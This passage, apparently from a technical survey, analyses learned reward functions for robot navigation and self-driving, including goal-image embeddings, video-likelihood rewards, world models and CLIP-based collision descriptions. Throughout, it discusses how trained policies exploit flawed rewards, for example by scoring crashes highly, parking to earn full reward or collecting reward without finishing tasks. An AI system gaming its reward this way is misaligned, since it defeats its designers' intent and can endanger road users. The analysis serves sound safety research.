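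More recent systems usually use an existing embedding network. The indoor robots in *120 Minutes and a Laptop* use DINOv3, a general-purpose vision network, without changing it. The reward function computes the cosine similarity between the goal picture and each of the last four camera views, then averages the four numbers. The reward is 0 until the average reaches 0.8, when the robot receives 1 and the episode ends. For example, similarities of 0.70, 0.78, 0.84 and 0.92 average 0.81, so the robot succeeds even though two of the views are below 0.8.

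If the threshold is too low, the robot receives the reward in places that only resemble the goal, and if it is too high, the robot never receives it. For the tests on real robots, the team lowered the threshold to 0.75 after calibrating it by hand against true arrivals, and people then reviewed every result to confirm that the robot had arrived. Nobody checked the rewards in this way during training, which ran without human involvement.

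Some pictures make poor goals at any threshold. When the robot stood right in front of a wall, its camera recorded an almost uniform surface, and using such views as goals made the policy worse. The team discarded them automatically by measuring how much the embeddings of small patches varied across the picture. A car would have the same problem with the back of a lorry filling the windscreen, or a road in thick fog.

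Within these limits the method works well. With two hours of random driving from each room and the larger of two versions of DINOv3, the four-legged robot reached its goal in 100% of trials in an empty room and 85% in both a furnished office and a larger, more complex room. With one hour of data, the figures were 85%, 38% and 38%. Three general navigation models, which had trained on far more data but never in these rooms, succeeded in between 8% and 25% of trials. The comparison measures how quickly a team can get a robot working in one particular place, whereas a car would have to reach goals on streets where it had never trained.

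### Measuring travel time

Two views can look alike but be a long drive apart. The opposite carriageway of a motorway is a few metres away, but a driver may have to go to the next junction to reach it.

Florensa and colleagues trained an embedding in which distance stands for the number of time steps needed to get from one view to another. The training needs only recordings of the policy's own runs, without labels. The procedure picks one picture from a run and another recorded up to 32 steps later, and treats the later picture as if it had been the goal all along. The run then counts as a success, and the network learns from the number of steps between the two pictures. If the policy needs at least h steps to reach the goal, the network should output γʰ. With a discount factor γ of 0.9, that is 0.90 for one step, 0.35 for ten steps and 0.03 for 32.

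In the run with the ball and the wall, this number rose steadily as the ball approached, while the pixel distance stayed flat. The policy still had trouble with goals far around the other side of the wall, possibly because it had rarely explored the way there.

Venkattaramanujam, Crawford and colleagues (2019), in *Self-supervised Learning of Distance Functions for Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, based the reward on a learned distance between states. They defined this distance as half the average number of steps needed to go from one state to the other and back. When the distance to the goal falls below a threshold, the policy earns a reward of 1 and the episode ends.

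If the network learns these travel times from the policy's own runs, the physical distance that the threshold allows changes during training. Suppose success means being within five steps of the goal. A policy that learns to cover the same ground in half the steps can then stop twice as far away and still succeed. Venkattaramanujam and colleagues describe this as an expanding sphere around the goal. They countered it by having the robot move at random at the end of each episode and learning distances only from those movements, since random movement doesn't get faster with practice. Moving at random is reasonable in a simulator, but not on a public road.

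Including the return trip in the distance causes a further problem on roads. On a one-way loop that takes ten minutes to drive, going from any point to the goal and back means driving the whole loop once, so the two trips average five minutes from everywhere. A car just before the goal and a car just past it would be equally far away, and the reward would be as flat as the pixel distance. Any straight-line distance between two embeddings has this weakness, because it is the same in both directions.

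### What a goal picture leaves out

A single photograph does not show how fast a robot is moving. Florensa and colleagues saw their policies oscillate around the goal position, most harmfully with a simulated robot arm, and attributed this partly to the missing velocity information. *120 Minutes and a Laptop* gives its policy four consecutive views, from which it can infer the robot's speed. The goal is still one picture, however, so it does not specify how fast the robot should be moving when it arrives.

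Averaging over four views does require the robot to stay near the goal, but only for about a second and a half, since it made about two decisions per second. A car travelling at 50 km/h covers 21 metres in that time. On a long straight road, views 21 metres apart might be similar enough for the car to earn the reward while driving past the goal without slowing down.

The goal picture also doesn't show how the car should get there. A car can reach a parking space by waiting its turn, or by crossing a solid line and forcing a cyclist to brake, and the final view is the same. Discounting favours the second route because it is faster. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 is worth 0.35 if the car arrives after ten steps and 0.28 if it first waits two steps for a pedestrian. The indoor robots had a laser scanner that stopped them before they hit anything, so their reward did not have to discourage collisions.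 Designers can add reward terms for what the picture leaves out, such as the angle of approach, but each added term can change which policy scores best.

A photograph also contains much that the driver does not care about. If someone photographs a parking space on a sunny morning with a blue van beside it, the sunlight and the van both affect the embedding. The policy may then fail on a rainy evening, or stop next to a different blue van. The same ambiguity led Langosco and colleagues' policy, which was trained to reach a yellow line, to go to a yellow gem.

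Embeddings from large vision networks tolerate some changes in a scene. *120 Minutes and a Laptop* repeated some of its tests while a person walked around in front of the camera and blocked the robot's path. The four-legged robot still reached all its goals, and a wheeled robot's success rate fell only from 92% to 88%. However, the test used five goals that had already proved highly reliable, and the policy had trained in the same office. Seasonal changes to a street, such as those between January and July, are larger than the change introduced in this test.

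### Rewarding likely video

A clip of good driving shows speed, gaps to other vehicles and the order of events, so it provides some of the information that a photograph lacks. A policy should use the clip as a sample of what good driving generally looks like rather than copy it frame by frame, because the traffic will be different next time.

VIPER, a method from 2023, uses footage in this way. Its designers first train a model on expert clips to predict what the next frame will look like. While the policy acts, the model assigns a probability to each new frame, and the reward is the logarithm of that probability:

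r = log p(next frame | frames so far)

The sum of these logarithms over a drive is the logarithm of the probability of the whole video. Training therefore pushes the policy to produce video that would be likely in the expert collection. No one has to record the experts' control inputs or write a reward for the task. Policies trained this way matched the experts' performance on simulated control tasks, video games and simulated robot arms.

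If the expert clips don't look like the policy's own camera view, the video prediction model will score every frame from the policy as unlikely. *RL from Cross-domain Videos with Video Prediction Models* (2026) addresses this with a second model, which translates the policy's view into the style of the expert footage before the prediction model scores it.

Vista, Gao and colleagues' system, can score an action before a car carries it out. It is a world model, which means that it predicts how a scene will develop if the car takes a given action. It produces these predictions as video and learned from 1,740 hours of human driving. To score an action, the system makes the prediction several times from different random starting points and measures how much the results disagree:

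R = exp(−average variance of the predictions)

An average variance of 0.1 gives a reward of 0.90, and one of 0.2 gives 0.82. The model was trained on many examples of sensible human driving, so its predictions for a sensible action should agree. Its predictions for an action that no human driver would take should be scattered. The reward requires neither a record of what the human driver did nor an object detector. Gao and colleagues argue that a detector developed on one collection of driving data could become a bottleneck in new places.

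### Familiar is not the same as safe

VIPER and Vista both reward what is familiar or predictable. Good driving in ordinary traffic usually is, but the match fails in both directions.

A safe scene can be hard to predict. On a quiet road, a model might give the next frame a probability of 0.9, and the reward is the natural logarithm of that, about −0.1. At a busy junction, traffic might move in ten equally likely ways, all of them safe. Each has a probability of 0.1, so the reward is about −2.3. The policy loses about 22 times as much per frame at the junction, even though it has done nothing wrong. It could raise its return by staying back from the junction or taking a quieter road.

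However, bad driving can be easy to predict. A crash is surprising, but it lasts only a few frames. Afterwards the car stands against a barrier and every frame looks like the one before, so the video is almost perfectly predictable. The same is true when a car fails to move off at a green light.

Vista's training footage causes a further weakness. *ReSim* (Yang, Chitta and colleagues, 2025) found that world models trained only on careful human driving tend to predict safe futures whatever the car does. When Vista was given a path that led off the road, its predicted video did not follow it. If the predictions all show a safe outcome for a dangerous action, their variance is small and the action earns a high reward.

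Çakar, Hamdan and colleagues, in *RELACS*, a poster from 2025, tested both methods on real driving videos from YouTube and compared them with a reward model of their own. These are the average scores:

| Method | Expert driving | Near crash | Crash | Rank correlation with quality of driving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vista | 0.89 | 0.88 | 0.87 | 0.15 |
| VIPER | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.36 | −0.25 |
| RELACS | 0.92 | 0.82 | 0.54 | 0.66 |

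A rank correlation of 1 means that a method ordered the videos perfectly, and 0 means that its order was unrelated to driving quality. Vista barely distinguished crashes from expert driving, and VIPER's order had a slightly negative correlation with driving quality. VIPER also gave the ordinary human driving in nuScenes, a standard collection of recorded drives, an average score of 0.32, lower than it gave the YouTube crashes. The look of the footage apparently affected VIPER's score at least as much as the driving did.

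The poster also compares three individual clips, which show expert driving, a crash and a safe but highly uncertain scene. RELACS gave 1.00 to two of them and 0.46 to the third, which must be the crash. Vista gave the crash 0.84 and VIPER gave it 0.36. Vista and VIPER gave their lowest scores, 0.77 and 0.22, to one of the two safe clips, most likely the uncertain scene. If so, both methods would have rewarded the crash more than a safe drive through an unusual situation.

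### Adding examples of bad driving

A model trained only on good driving can estimate how likely a clip is among good drives, but judging the clip also requires knowing how likely it is among bad ones. Suppose an unusual but safe manoeuvre appears in one in 1,000 good clips and one in 100,000 bad ones, while tailgating appears in one in 100 good clips and one in ten bad ones. Judged only by likelihood among good clips, tailgating scores ten times higher than the manoeuvre. But if good and bad clips are equally common overall, a clip of the manoeuvre has a 99% chance of being good, and a clip of tailgating only 9%.

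Recorded drives contain few crashes, and nobody can stage thousands of them on real roads, so Çakar and colleagues used the CARLA simulator. Their data set, COCA, contains expert drives and counterfactual ones, which show what happens if the car acts differently, such as by going left, right or straight on, or by not braking.

Comparing a good drive with a bad one on the same street in the same light also helps keep the network from rewarding incidental details, because the scenery cannot explain why one drive scores higher. A network that learned to reward sunshine or empty pavements would get such pairs wrong.

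RELACS predicts several quantities from a short video clip, including a penalty for infractions, the value of the car's current situation and the distance covered. On test drives from COCA, its score rose with the true score, from an average of 0.37 for the worst group of drives to 0.99 for the best. The rank correlation was 0.80, compared with 0.08 for Vista and 0.11 for VIPER. The YouTube results suggest that much of this ability carries over from simulated to real footage, although the correlation fell to 0.66.

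RELACS scores are not yet a safe basis for training. Real crashes still averaged 0.54. If a policy earned the score of each clip in turn, ten clips of expert driving would earn 9.2, and ten clips with one crash among them would earn about 8.8. The crash would lower the return by only 4%, unless it also ended the drive. The prediction of distance covered also rises with speed. On clips from NAVSIM, a benchmark built from recorded drives on real roads, it averaged 0.19 for slower driving, 0.29 for the real speed and 0.38 for faster driving. If the distance counts towards the reward, the infraction penalty has to be accurate enough to stop the policy from simply speeding up. Çakar and colleagues report no policy trained with RELACS, so it is unknown how reliable the scores remain when a policy tries to raise them.

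### Choosing between two plans

Yang and colleagues applied the same idea to plans that a car has not yet carried out. They trained a world model, ReSim, on real footage and on about 88,000 short clips from CARLA, roughly half of them hazardous. In the hazardous clips, a competent program drove for one second, then a second program took over for four seconds and turned the wheel, forced a lane change, or switched off the brakes and accelerated into the vehicle ahead.

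A second network, Video2Reward, learned to predict CARLA's infraction score from such clips. The score drops for collisions, running traffic lights, leaving the road and driving unreasonably slowly. To judge a plan, ReSim produces four seconds of video showing what would happen, and Video2Reward scores it.

The team tested this on 300 difficult NAVSIM situations, chosen so that one of two driving policies failed and the other succeeded. They used NAVSIM's own driving score, which combines safety, progress and comfort on a scale from 0 to 100:

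| Way of choosing the plan | Driving score |
|---|---|
| Always the first policy | 47.7 |
| Always the second policy | 47.2 |
| Vista's reward | 59.2 |
| Average of the two plans | 66.8 |
| Video2Reward, with a world model that had no CARLA clips | 69.7 |
| Video2Reward, with the full ReSim model | 74.1 |
| Perfect choice | 94.2 |

Vista's reward did better than using one policy throughout but worse than averaging the two plans, which involves no judgement. Most of the gain over Vista appeared when only the reward network had learned from examples of bad driving, although the world models also differed in other ways. Training the world model on the hazardous clips too raised the score by another 4.4 points, presumably because it could then show a bad plan going wrong.

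The method is too slow to use in a moving car, because producing four seconds of video takes two minutes on a powerful graphics processor. Yang and colleagues leave it to future work to train policies inside the predicted world.

### DriveReward

*DriveReward* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses a learned reward to train policies. The reward model receives a front-camera image, the car's speed and acceleration, a navigation instruction such as "turn left", and a planned path. It outputs its reasoning and then seven scores for the path. It does not have to generate video, and with about a billion parameters it is small for a model that handles both pictures and text.

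The training data consist of at least 200,000 examples built on real driving images. For each image, the team collected the path the human driver took, other paths that suited the car's speed, and paths proposed by driving policies. Many of these would have ended badly. A conventional simulator calculated whether each path led to a collision, left the road, made progress, kept a safe time to contact and was comfortable. A fixed rule checked whether each path followed the navigation instruction, and about 30% did not.

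The remaining score, for legality, came from Qwen3.5, a much larger vision–language model. It gave 0 for running a red light, 0.5 for crossing a solid line and 1 for doing neither. To help it, the team drew the path onto the image and marked where the simulator had found a collision or a departure from the road. The team trained the reward model on images without these additions.

On 5,000 test examples, the reward model judged collisions correctly in 80.6% of cases and departures from the road in 81.2%. The best general-purpose model in the comparison, with eight times as many parameters, reached 64.2% and 63.7%. The reward model scored 97.6% on legality, but this figure measures agreement with Qwen3.5 rather than with the law. Violations were also rare in the data, so a model that called every path legal would also have scored well.

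Chen and colleagues then trained a driving policy in CARLA, starting from one that had learned by imitation:

| Training | Driving score | Successful drives | Comfort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 40.2 | 14.5% | 42.9 |
| Learned reward | 51.4 | 20.8% | 19.2 |
| Rule-based reward | 55.0 | 25.0% | 14.8 |
| Rule-based reward plus learned scores for instructions and legality | 57.1 | 27.2% | 11.4 |

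The learned reward improved the driving score about three quarters as much as the rule-based reward did. It did not need the exact positions of other vehicles, and it had never trained on images from the simulator used in the test. Adding two of its scores to the rule-based reward improved the result further. This is the best evidence so far that a reward model trained on good and bad examples can guide a driving policy.

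Comfort fell sharply in every case. The reward model's mistakes are probably not the main reason, because the rule-based reward made it fall further. The formula behind both rewards is a likelier cause:

reward = no collision × on the road × (5 × progress + 5 × time to contact + 2 × comfort) / 12

A completely uncomfortable drive loses at most 2/12, or 0.17. A policy can make up for that by raising its progress score by 0.4. The learned reward uses the same formula with predicted values instead of calculated ones, so it weights comfort and progress the same way.

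Chen and colleagues also used the model to choose the best of four plans from a finished policy. The overall driving score rose only from 90.3 to 90.5, while a perfect choice would have reached 93.0. Choosing by the learned reward made the car faster but slightly less safe. Progress rose from 84.4 to 87.1, but scores fell for avoiding collisions (98.4 to 98.0), staying on the road (97.8 to 97.5), and time to contact (95.2 to 94.1).

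This is to be expected from a model that misjudges one collision in five. The highest-scoring plan is often good, but it may be a fast one whose danger the model missed. Reinforcement learning searches far more than four alternatives, so it has more chances to find such mistakes.

### What bad examples can supply

Examples of bad driving appear to teach a reward model something that good examples cannot. Rewards based only on good footage barely distinguished crashes from expert driving, while RELACS, trained on simulated videos, could distinguish them in real ones. But RELACS, Video2Reward and DriveReward also learned from explicit scores for each example, whereas Vista and VIPER had no such scores. None of the three teams that used scores trained the same reward model with and without the bad examples, so the results do not show how much of the improvement came from the examples and how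 much from the scores.

Those scores mostly come from rules written for a simulator or for recorded drives with known positions. The learned model lets a designer apply the rules to ordinary video, where exact positions are unknown, but the designer still has to decide what to penalise. Yang and colleagues' hazardous clips include a car that accelerates into the vehicle in front, and the infraction score drops when the two collide. A car that follows five metres behind another at motorway speed without crashing commits none of the infractions they list, so the score gives a reward model no training signal to penalise it.

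## Scoring images against a description of what must not happen

RELACS and DriveReward learned to recognise bad driving from large sets of scored examples. A reward based on a written description of a bad event needs no scored examples, because CLIP, the network trained on captioned pictures, can already compare the description with a camera view. *LORD* (Ye, Tao and colleagues, 2024) trained driving policies with such a reward, which rises as the scene looks less like a collision.

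### What CLIP learns from captions

Most image–text rewards use CLIP. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021) introduced CLIP, which was trained on 400 million pictures with accompanying text.

Each training step takes a batch of pictures with their captions and computes the cosine similarity of every picture with every caption. Three pairs give nine similarities, and training raises those of the three matching pairs relative to the other six. A caption therefore only has to fit its own picture better than the other captions do. If the pictures show a beach, a cat and a car crash, the word "car" is enough to identify the crash picture, and the network learns little about how a crash differs from ordinary traffic.

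In *CLIPScore*, Hessel, Holtzman and colleagues (2021) tested how well CLIP scores captions. For each of 32,000 pictures, they compared a correct caption with one that had a single wrong noun, such as "motorcycle" instead of "bicycle". CLIP gave the correct caption the higher similarity 87% of the time. The similarities they observed were never negative and generally fell between about 0 and 0.4.

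### One sentence as the whole reward

The simplest image–text reward is the similarity itself:

r = sim(camera view, description)

*Vision-Language Models Are Zero-Shot Reward Models for Reinforcement Learning* (Rocamonde, Montesinos and colleagues, 2023) trained a simulated humanoid robot by using a vision-language model to score images of it against sentences such as "a humanoid robot kneeling". Policies succeeded in all 100 test runs on five of eight tasks, including kneeling and doing the splits. The success rate was 64% for hands on hips and 0% for crossed arms, two poses that look much like ordinary standing.

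With the simulator's standard colours, the policy knelt successfully in 36% of runs. More realistic colours raised this to 91%, and a better camera position raised it to 100%. Policies trained with the three smaller CLIP models never learned to kneel, while those trained with the largest succeeded in every run. Accuracy at distinguishing kneeling from other poses improved steadily with model size, but this didn't predict the size at which policy training would start to work.

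*Vision-Language Models as a Source of Rewards* (Baumli, Baveja and colleagues, 2023) also found that larger models gave more accurate rewards and better policies. When a policy had to open apps on a simulated phone, a description of the finished state ("Screenshot of [app] on Android") worked better than an instruction to open the app. This makes sense for a network trained on captions, which usually describe what a picture shows.

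A similarity score also responds to things the description does not mention. *MARVL* (2026) found that embeddings of simulated robot tasks grouped by camera viewpoint rather than by task. Rocamonde and colleagues had tried to remove such irrelevant content with a neutral baseline description, such as "a humanoid robot". Let s, g and b be the embeddings of the view, the goal and the baseline, each scaled to length 1, and let p be the point closest to s on the straight line through b and g. The reward is then

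r = 1 − ½ ‖αp + (1 − α)s − g‖²

This equals the plain cosine similarity when α = 0 and depends only on the position along the line from "a humanoid robot" to "a humanoid robot kneeling" when α = 1. Most values in between worked better than either extreme, possibly because the line misses some of what matters about kneeling.

### Rewards for the wrong picture

A false positive is a reward for behaviour that does not fit the description, and a false negative is a missing reward for behaviour that does. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *The Dark Side of Rich Rewards*, studied both errors in three games, using reward models that compared gameplay with written instructions. When the researchers negated an instruction, swapped the order of two steps or removed a step, the scores stayed high even though the gameplay no longer matched the instruction. In Montezuma's Revenge, policies collected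 rewards for falling off cliffs. In Minigrid, a policy scored 24.9 with the game's own reward alone and 12.4 with an added image–text reward.

Huang, Liu and colleagues tested whether missed rewards or false positives do more harm, using artificial reward functions built from the true state of the game. One left out the reward for a certain share of the sub-goals. The other rewarded every sub-goal but also gave a one-off reward of 0.1 at locations covering a certain share of the map. The false positives lowered the final score more. The researchers argue that a policy rewarded for an unfinished step still has to go back and complete it, so the reward overstates its progress.

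The comparison is somewhat uneven, because a tenth of a map contains many more places than a tenth of its sub-goals. The team also concede that their tasks, in which the game itself gives very few rewards, may exaggerate the harm from false positives. The result gives good reason to worry about false positives in driving, but does not show how much worse they would be there.

Newer models make the same kind of error. *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (2026) describes a robot policy that collected high rewards from a vision–language model on a nut-assembly task without ever completing it. In *RoboReward* (2026), a model trained on robot data gave 5 out of 5 to a run that ended with a toy monkey held above a towel instead of clearly placed on it.

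A stricter threshold helps. *VLAW* (2026) counts a robot's run as successful only if the model assigns a probability above 0.8 to the answer "yes", which substantially reduced false positives in 40 runs checked by hand. Huang, Liu and colleagues gave a one-off reward only when similarity exceeded a high threshold, and the Minigrid score rose from 12.4 to 31.2. The same change made little difference in Montezuma's Revenge, where the stricter reward was also rarer.

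### Why describe the collision?

Ye and colleagues begin with the premise that an image–text reward works when the description has a recognisable look, as "kneeling" does. "Drive safely" has no single look. A car waiting at a red light and a car overtaking on an empty motorway can both be driving safely, and the two scenes have little in common. A collision, they argue, is easier to picture. They therefore reward the policy for its distance from a collision:

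r = 1 − sim(observation, "a collision is happening")

The claim about safe driving is convincing, and *VLM-RL* later adopted it. The claim about collisions is weaker, because a head-on crash looks very different from a scraped door, and a still picture of a gentle bump may look like two cars parked close together. *DriveVLM-RL* argues that fixed descriptions cannot capture how traffic risk develops over time. A driver has to respond differently to a pedestrian standing on the pavement and one stepping onto the road, even if both are equally far from the car.

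The argument also depends on the unstated premise that a scene unlike a collision shows good driving. But a car speeding through a red light at an empty junction looks nothing like a collision. Ye and colleagues suggest adding descriptions of other undesired behaviour, including running red lights, though they tested only the collision description.

The tests with negated instructions suggest that the description "no collision is happening" would fail, because pictures of collisions would still score high. LORD's formula avoids this problem by applying the negation in the arithmetic, outside the network.

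However, the subtraction also reverses the effect of CLIP's mistakes. A policy misses out on a reward when CLIP fails to recognise a kneeling robot (a false negative), but under LORD it receives a high reward for crashing when CLIP fails to recognise a collision (a false positive). The games suggest that false positives are the more harmful kind of error.

### Pictures, clips and sentences

Ye and colleagues used Highway-env, a simple simulator that shows motorway traffic from above. The policy received a list of vehicles with their positions, speeds and headings, and chose lane changes and speeds. Only the reward function used images, in two of the three versions.

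The image version gave CLIP a single picture centred on the policy's car. Highway-env normally draws this car as a green rectangle and the others as blue ones, and CLIP's training data probably contained few cars drawn this way. Ye and colleagues replaced the rectangles with realistic images of a white car and blue cars, removed the background, and changed the description to "White car collides with a blue car." Rocamonde and colleagues' results suggest this was sensible, but Ye and colleagues did not report a policy trained with the original rectangles, so the benefit is unknown.

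The picture also covered little road. It was 224 pixels wide at a scale of 10, which in Highway-env means 10 pixels per metre, so it extended about 11 metres ahead of the car's centre. If the car was closing on slower traffic at 10 metres per second, the other car would be in the picture for about a second before impact.

The video version used the latest 30 frames, or two seconds, so that speed and acceleration could affect the score. It used S3D, a network trained on clips of people demonstrating everyday tasks, to compare the frames with the same description.

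The text version used a written sentence instead of an image. A program calculated the time to collision from the vehicles' true positions and speeds, and wrote a sentence such as "A collision will be happening in 3s." or "No foreseeable collision in 5s." A language model then compared the sentence with "a collision is happening". This method is roundabout, because the program could have based the reward directly on the time to collision.

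### Results in Highway-env

Ye and colleagues trained every policy in the lightest of three traffic settings and tested it in all three. Each test consisted of 17 drives, each with a different random seed (a number that fixes the traffic). A drive succeeded if the car went 30 steps without a collision.

They compared LORD with three alternatives. The first was GRAD, an earlier method whose reward was 0.2 per step plus up to 0.8 for speed. The second paid only the constant. The third rewarded similarity to a description of safe driving, such as "White car drives safely." These are the successful drives out of 17:

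| Reward | Light traffic (training) | Denser traffic | Densest traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant plus speed (GRAD) | 16 | 15 | 10 |
| Constant only | 17 | 15 | 9 |
| LORD, image | 17 | 15 | 11 |
| LORD, video | 17 | 15 | 14 |
| LORD, text | 17 | 16 | 10 |
| "Drives safely", image | 12 | 8 | 5 |
| "Drives safely", video | 17 | 13 | 10 |
| "Drives safely", text | 17 | 13 | 4 |

LORD did better than the "drives safely" version in seven of the nine comparisons and equally well in the other two. Over all three settings and all three kinds of observation, LORD's policies succeeded in 86% of drives and the "drives safely" policies in 65%.

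Ye and colleagues also plotted the rewards against the distance to the car ahead and the difference in speed. All three versions of LORD gave lower rewards to collisions with the car in front, and the reward tended to fall as a collision came closer. The similarity to the collision description therefore contains some information about danger. GRAD rewarded speed, so its reward stayed high even in collisions.

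### Paying for survival

LORD's reward is positive at every step and a crash ends the drive, so every extra step without a crash adds to the return, regardless of what the description contributes to the reward.

Hessel and colleagues observed similarities between 0 and 0.4, which would put the reward between 0.6 and 1. Ye and colleagues used a different CLIP model and drawn cars, so their values may differ. Suppose the similarity is 0.2 in open traffic and 0.3 when another car is dangerously close. Without discounting, a 60-step training drive earns 60 × 0.8 = 48 in open traffic and 60 × 0.7 = 42 if the car is dangerously close to others all the way. A drive in open traffic that ends in a crash after 20 steps earns about 16. Avoiding the crash therefore adds 32 points, while keeping a safe distance adds only 6.

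An agent can learn a lot from a reward for survival alone. In *Discriminator-Actor-Critic*, Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues (2018) trained a simulated hopping robot with the same positive reward at every step. It reached about a third of an expert's performance without any information about how the expert moved. They warn that when a learned reward is always positive, it is hard to tell whether good performance comes from what the reward function learned or from the incentive to survive.

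Ye and colleagues' constant reward lets us separate the two. With it, 41 of 51 drives (80%) succeeded across the three settings, which is about three quarters of the way from the "drives safely" version's 65% to LORD's 86%. That leaves about six percentage points attributable to the description, and more than half of that comes from the video version in the densest traffic.

The two descriptions were also tested with different reward formulas. LORD's reward was 1 minus the similarity, while the "drives safely" reward was the similarity itself. If that similarity is around 0.2, an error of 0.1 changes the reward by half, but the same error changes a LORD reward of 0.8 by an eighth. LORD may have done better partly because its large constant made CLIP's errors matter less. Adding the same constant to both versions would have tested this.

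Another experiment comes closer to isolating the effect of the description. Ye and colleagues added a speed reward to the text version, which made it similar to GRAD with the constant replaced by the similarity term. The resulting policy was safer than GRAD by only one drive. Both succeeded in 16 of 17 drives in light traffic, and in the densest traffic the new policy succeeded in 11 of 17 and GRAD in 10. The new policy also travelled somewhat farther in the densest traffic, averaging 716 metres against 665.

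If the car could stop, LORD's reward would give a policy little reason to move, because a car parked on an empty hard shoulder looks nothing like a collision. The Highway-env tests didn't expose this loophole because the controls allowed only target speeds from 20 to 40 metres per second. In light traffic, the constant-reward policy covered 610 metres in 30 seconds, an average of 20.3 metres per second, so it had learned to drive about as slowly as it could. LORD's policies averaged 21 to 23 metres per second, and GRAD's about 31.

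### What 17 drives can show

The most impressive result is in the densest traffic, where the video version succeeded in 14 of 17 drives, compared with 9 of 17 for the constant reward. With so few drives, the 95% confidence intervals for the true success rates are wide, running from 59% to 94% for the video version and from 31% to 74% for the constant reward.

If the two policies were equally good, a gap of five or more drives in either direction would occur about 14% of the time. Testing both policies in the same 17 traffic situations makes the comparison somewhat more sensitive, but even in the most favourable case, where the video version succeeded in every drive that the constant-reward policy completed and in five more, the probability would be about 6%. The video version was also the best of three, and the best of several noisy results tends to look better than it is. Detecting a true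 difference of this size 80% of the time would take about 36 drives per policy.

In the densest traffic, the other versions lead by only two drives with images and one with text, which is too little to mean much. The advantage over "drives safely" is more convincing because it appears with all three kinds of observation, although the problem with the constant applies to it.

Two policies trained with the same reward can turn out differently because they start from different random settings and meet different traffic. Ye and colleagues report no repeated training runs, and more test drives would not show how large this variation is. The 17 drives therefore measure how well particular policies handled new traffic, but they give much less evidence of how reliably the reward produces similar policies.

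### Warnings before a crash

In *Seeing Before Colliding*, Tetteh and Fleming (2026) repeated their training runs and tested whether CLIP could warn of a crash in a racing simulator. They scored each frame by its CLIP similarity to safe and dangerous descriptions, such as "the racecar is about to crash into the barrier." The score ranked a random dangerous frame above a random safe one 82% of the time on a track with four cones and 78% of the time with eight concrete barricades, compared with 50% for guessing.

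They then used CLIP in training. Their method penalizes collisions and adjusts the weight of the penalty during training. The weight normally rises when a policy exceeds its collision limit. They made it also rise when views resembled the descriptions of danger, and they added CLIP terms to the reward.

In MetaDrive, a driving simulator with a front camera, Tetteh and Fleming counted the test drives whose collision cost exceeded four times the budget. With CLIP, the share fell from 41% to 26% in medium traffic, where cars were merging. It rose from 30% to 35% in light traffic and fell from 33% to 31% in heavy traffic, but these differences were too small to distinguish from chance. Tetteh and Fleming point out that in light traffic the front camera rarely showed a collision coming before the impact, so CLIP had little visual evidence to use. Replacing CLIP with a vision–language model about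 80 times larger did not reduce collision costs on the racing track, so the benefit of size that Rocamonde and colleagues found does not extend to every task.

Five training runs in heavy traffic, identical except for their random seeds, ended with weights on the collision cost ranging from 0.10 to 0.93. In the run with the lowest weight, 55% of test drives exceeded the limit. A single run could have made the method look much better or worse than it was.

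This method also pushes the weight upward almost all the time, whether or not the drives were dangerous. The danger score is (similarity + 1) / 2, and the weight rises whenever the average score exceeds 0.5, meaning the average similarity is above zero, as CLIP similarities almost always are. In heavy traffic, the average score was about 0.60 in all five runs. Some of the improvement in medium traffic may therefore have come from the steady push rather than from CLIP detecting danger. Raising the threshold to the average score in ordinary traffic would remove most of that push and leave the part that depends on what the camera shows.

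## Scoring desired and undesired descriptions together

LORD's reward depends only on how little a scene resembles a collision. *VLM-RL* adds a description of what the road should look like. Its good description is "the road is clear with no car accidents", and its bad one is "two cars have collided with each other on the road". The raw score is half the similarity to the first minus half the similarity to the second:

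c = ½ sim(image, good) − ½ sim(image, bad)

If CLIP gives an image a similarity of 0.21 to the good description and 0.25 to the bad one, the score is 0.105 − 0.125 = −0.02.

The subtraction cancels the similarity that the image has to both sentences. Any picture of a road with cars on it resembles both to some degree, regardless of how well the policy drives. The subtraction also removes the large constant in LORD's reward. The remaining difference is small, so the reward function has to scale it up before it can affect the driving.

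### From a score to a speed

The reward function first limits the score to the band from −0.03 to 0, then stretches that band to run from 0 to 1:

s = (c + 0.03) / 0.03

A score at or below −0.03 becomes 0, and a score at or above 0 becomes 1, so an image that fits both descriptions equally well counts as fully safe. Between these limits, a score of −0.02 becomes 0.33. The team chose the limits by experiment.

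The result sets a target speed, which is s times the maximum speed. The speed term then measures how close the car's actual speed v is to the target:

speed term = 1 − |v − s × v_max| / v_max

Finally, the reward function multiplies the speed term by three others, each between 0 and 1, for staying near the lane centre, pointing along the road and not weaving:

r = speed × centre × heading × stability

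The image therefore affects only how fast the car should go. The simulator supplies the route and the lane, which determine where it should go.

The band is 0.03 wide, so a change of 0.003 in the raw score moves the target speed by a tenth of the maximum, or 3 km/h with a maximum of 30 km/h. Because the formula halves each similarity, a change of 0.006 in one of them, for example from 0.250 to 0.244, has the same effect. That is about 1.5% of the range of similarities that Hessel and colleagues observed. A change in the light or in the colour of a nearby van could plausibly cause a shift that small.

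### What a parked car earns

At a standstill, v is zero and the speed term reduces to 1 − s. When the image scores as fully dangerous, the target speed is zero and a parked car earns the full speed term. These are the values for an assumed maximum of 30 km/h:

| Raw score | Target speed | Parked | At 15 km/h | At 30 km/h |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.03 or lower | 0 km/h | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.00 |
| −0.02 | 10 km/h | 0.67 | 0.83 | 0.33 |
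| −0.01 | 20 km/h | 0.33 | 0.83 | 0.67 |
| 0 or higher | 30 km/h | 0.00 | 0.50 | 1.00 |

The other three terms do not discourage the car from stopping. A car that stops in the middle of its lane, pointing along the road, has perfect lane position and heading and cannot weave, so the whole product is 1, as much as any moving car can earn in a step.

On a clear road that CLIP scores correctly, the policy earns nothing by parking and has to drive. This makes the loophole much narrower than LORD's, but the policy can still earn reward by parking where the view keeps scoring as dangerous, such as behind a stationary car, or where CLIP scores an ordinary road incorrectly. In an example from *VLM-RL*, the reward was highest while the policy's car stood still behind a stopped vehicle, and fell sharply when it began to move again. This reward is correct if the vehicle ahead is waiting in a queue,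 but if it has broken down, the policy earns full reward for waiting behind it and loses reward for trying to pass.

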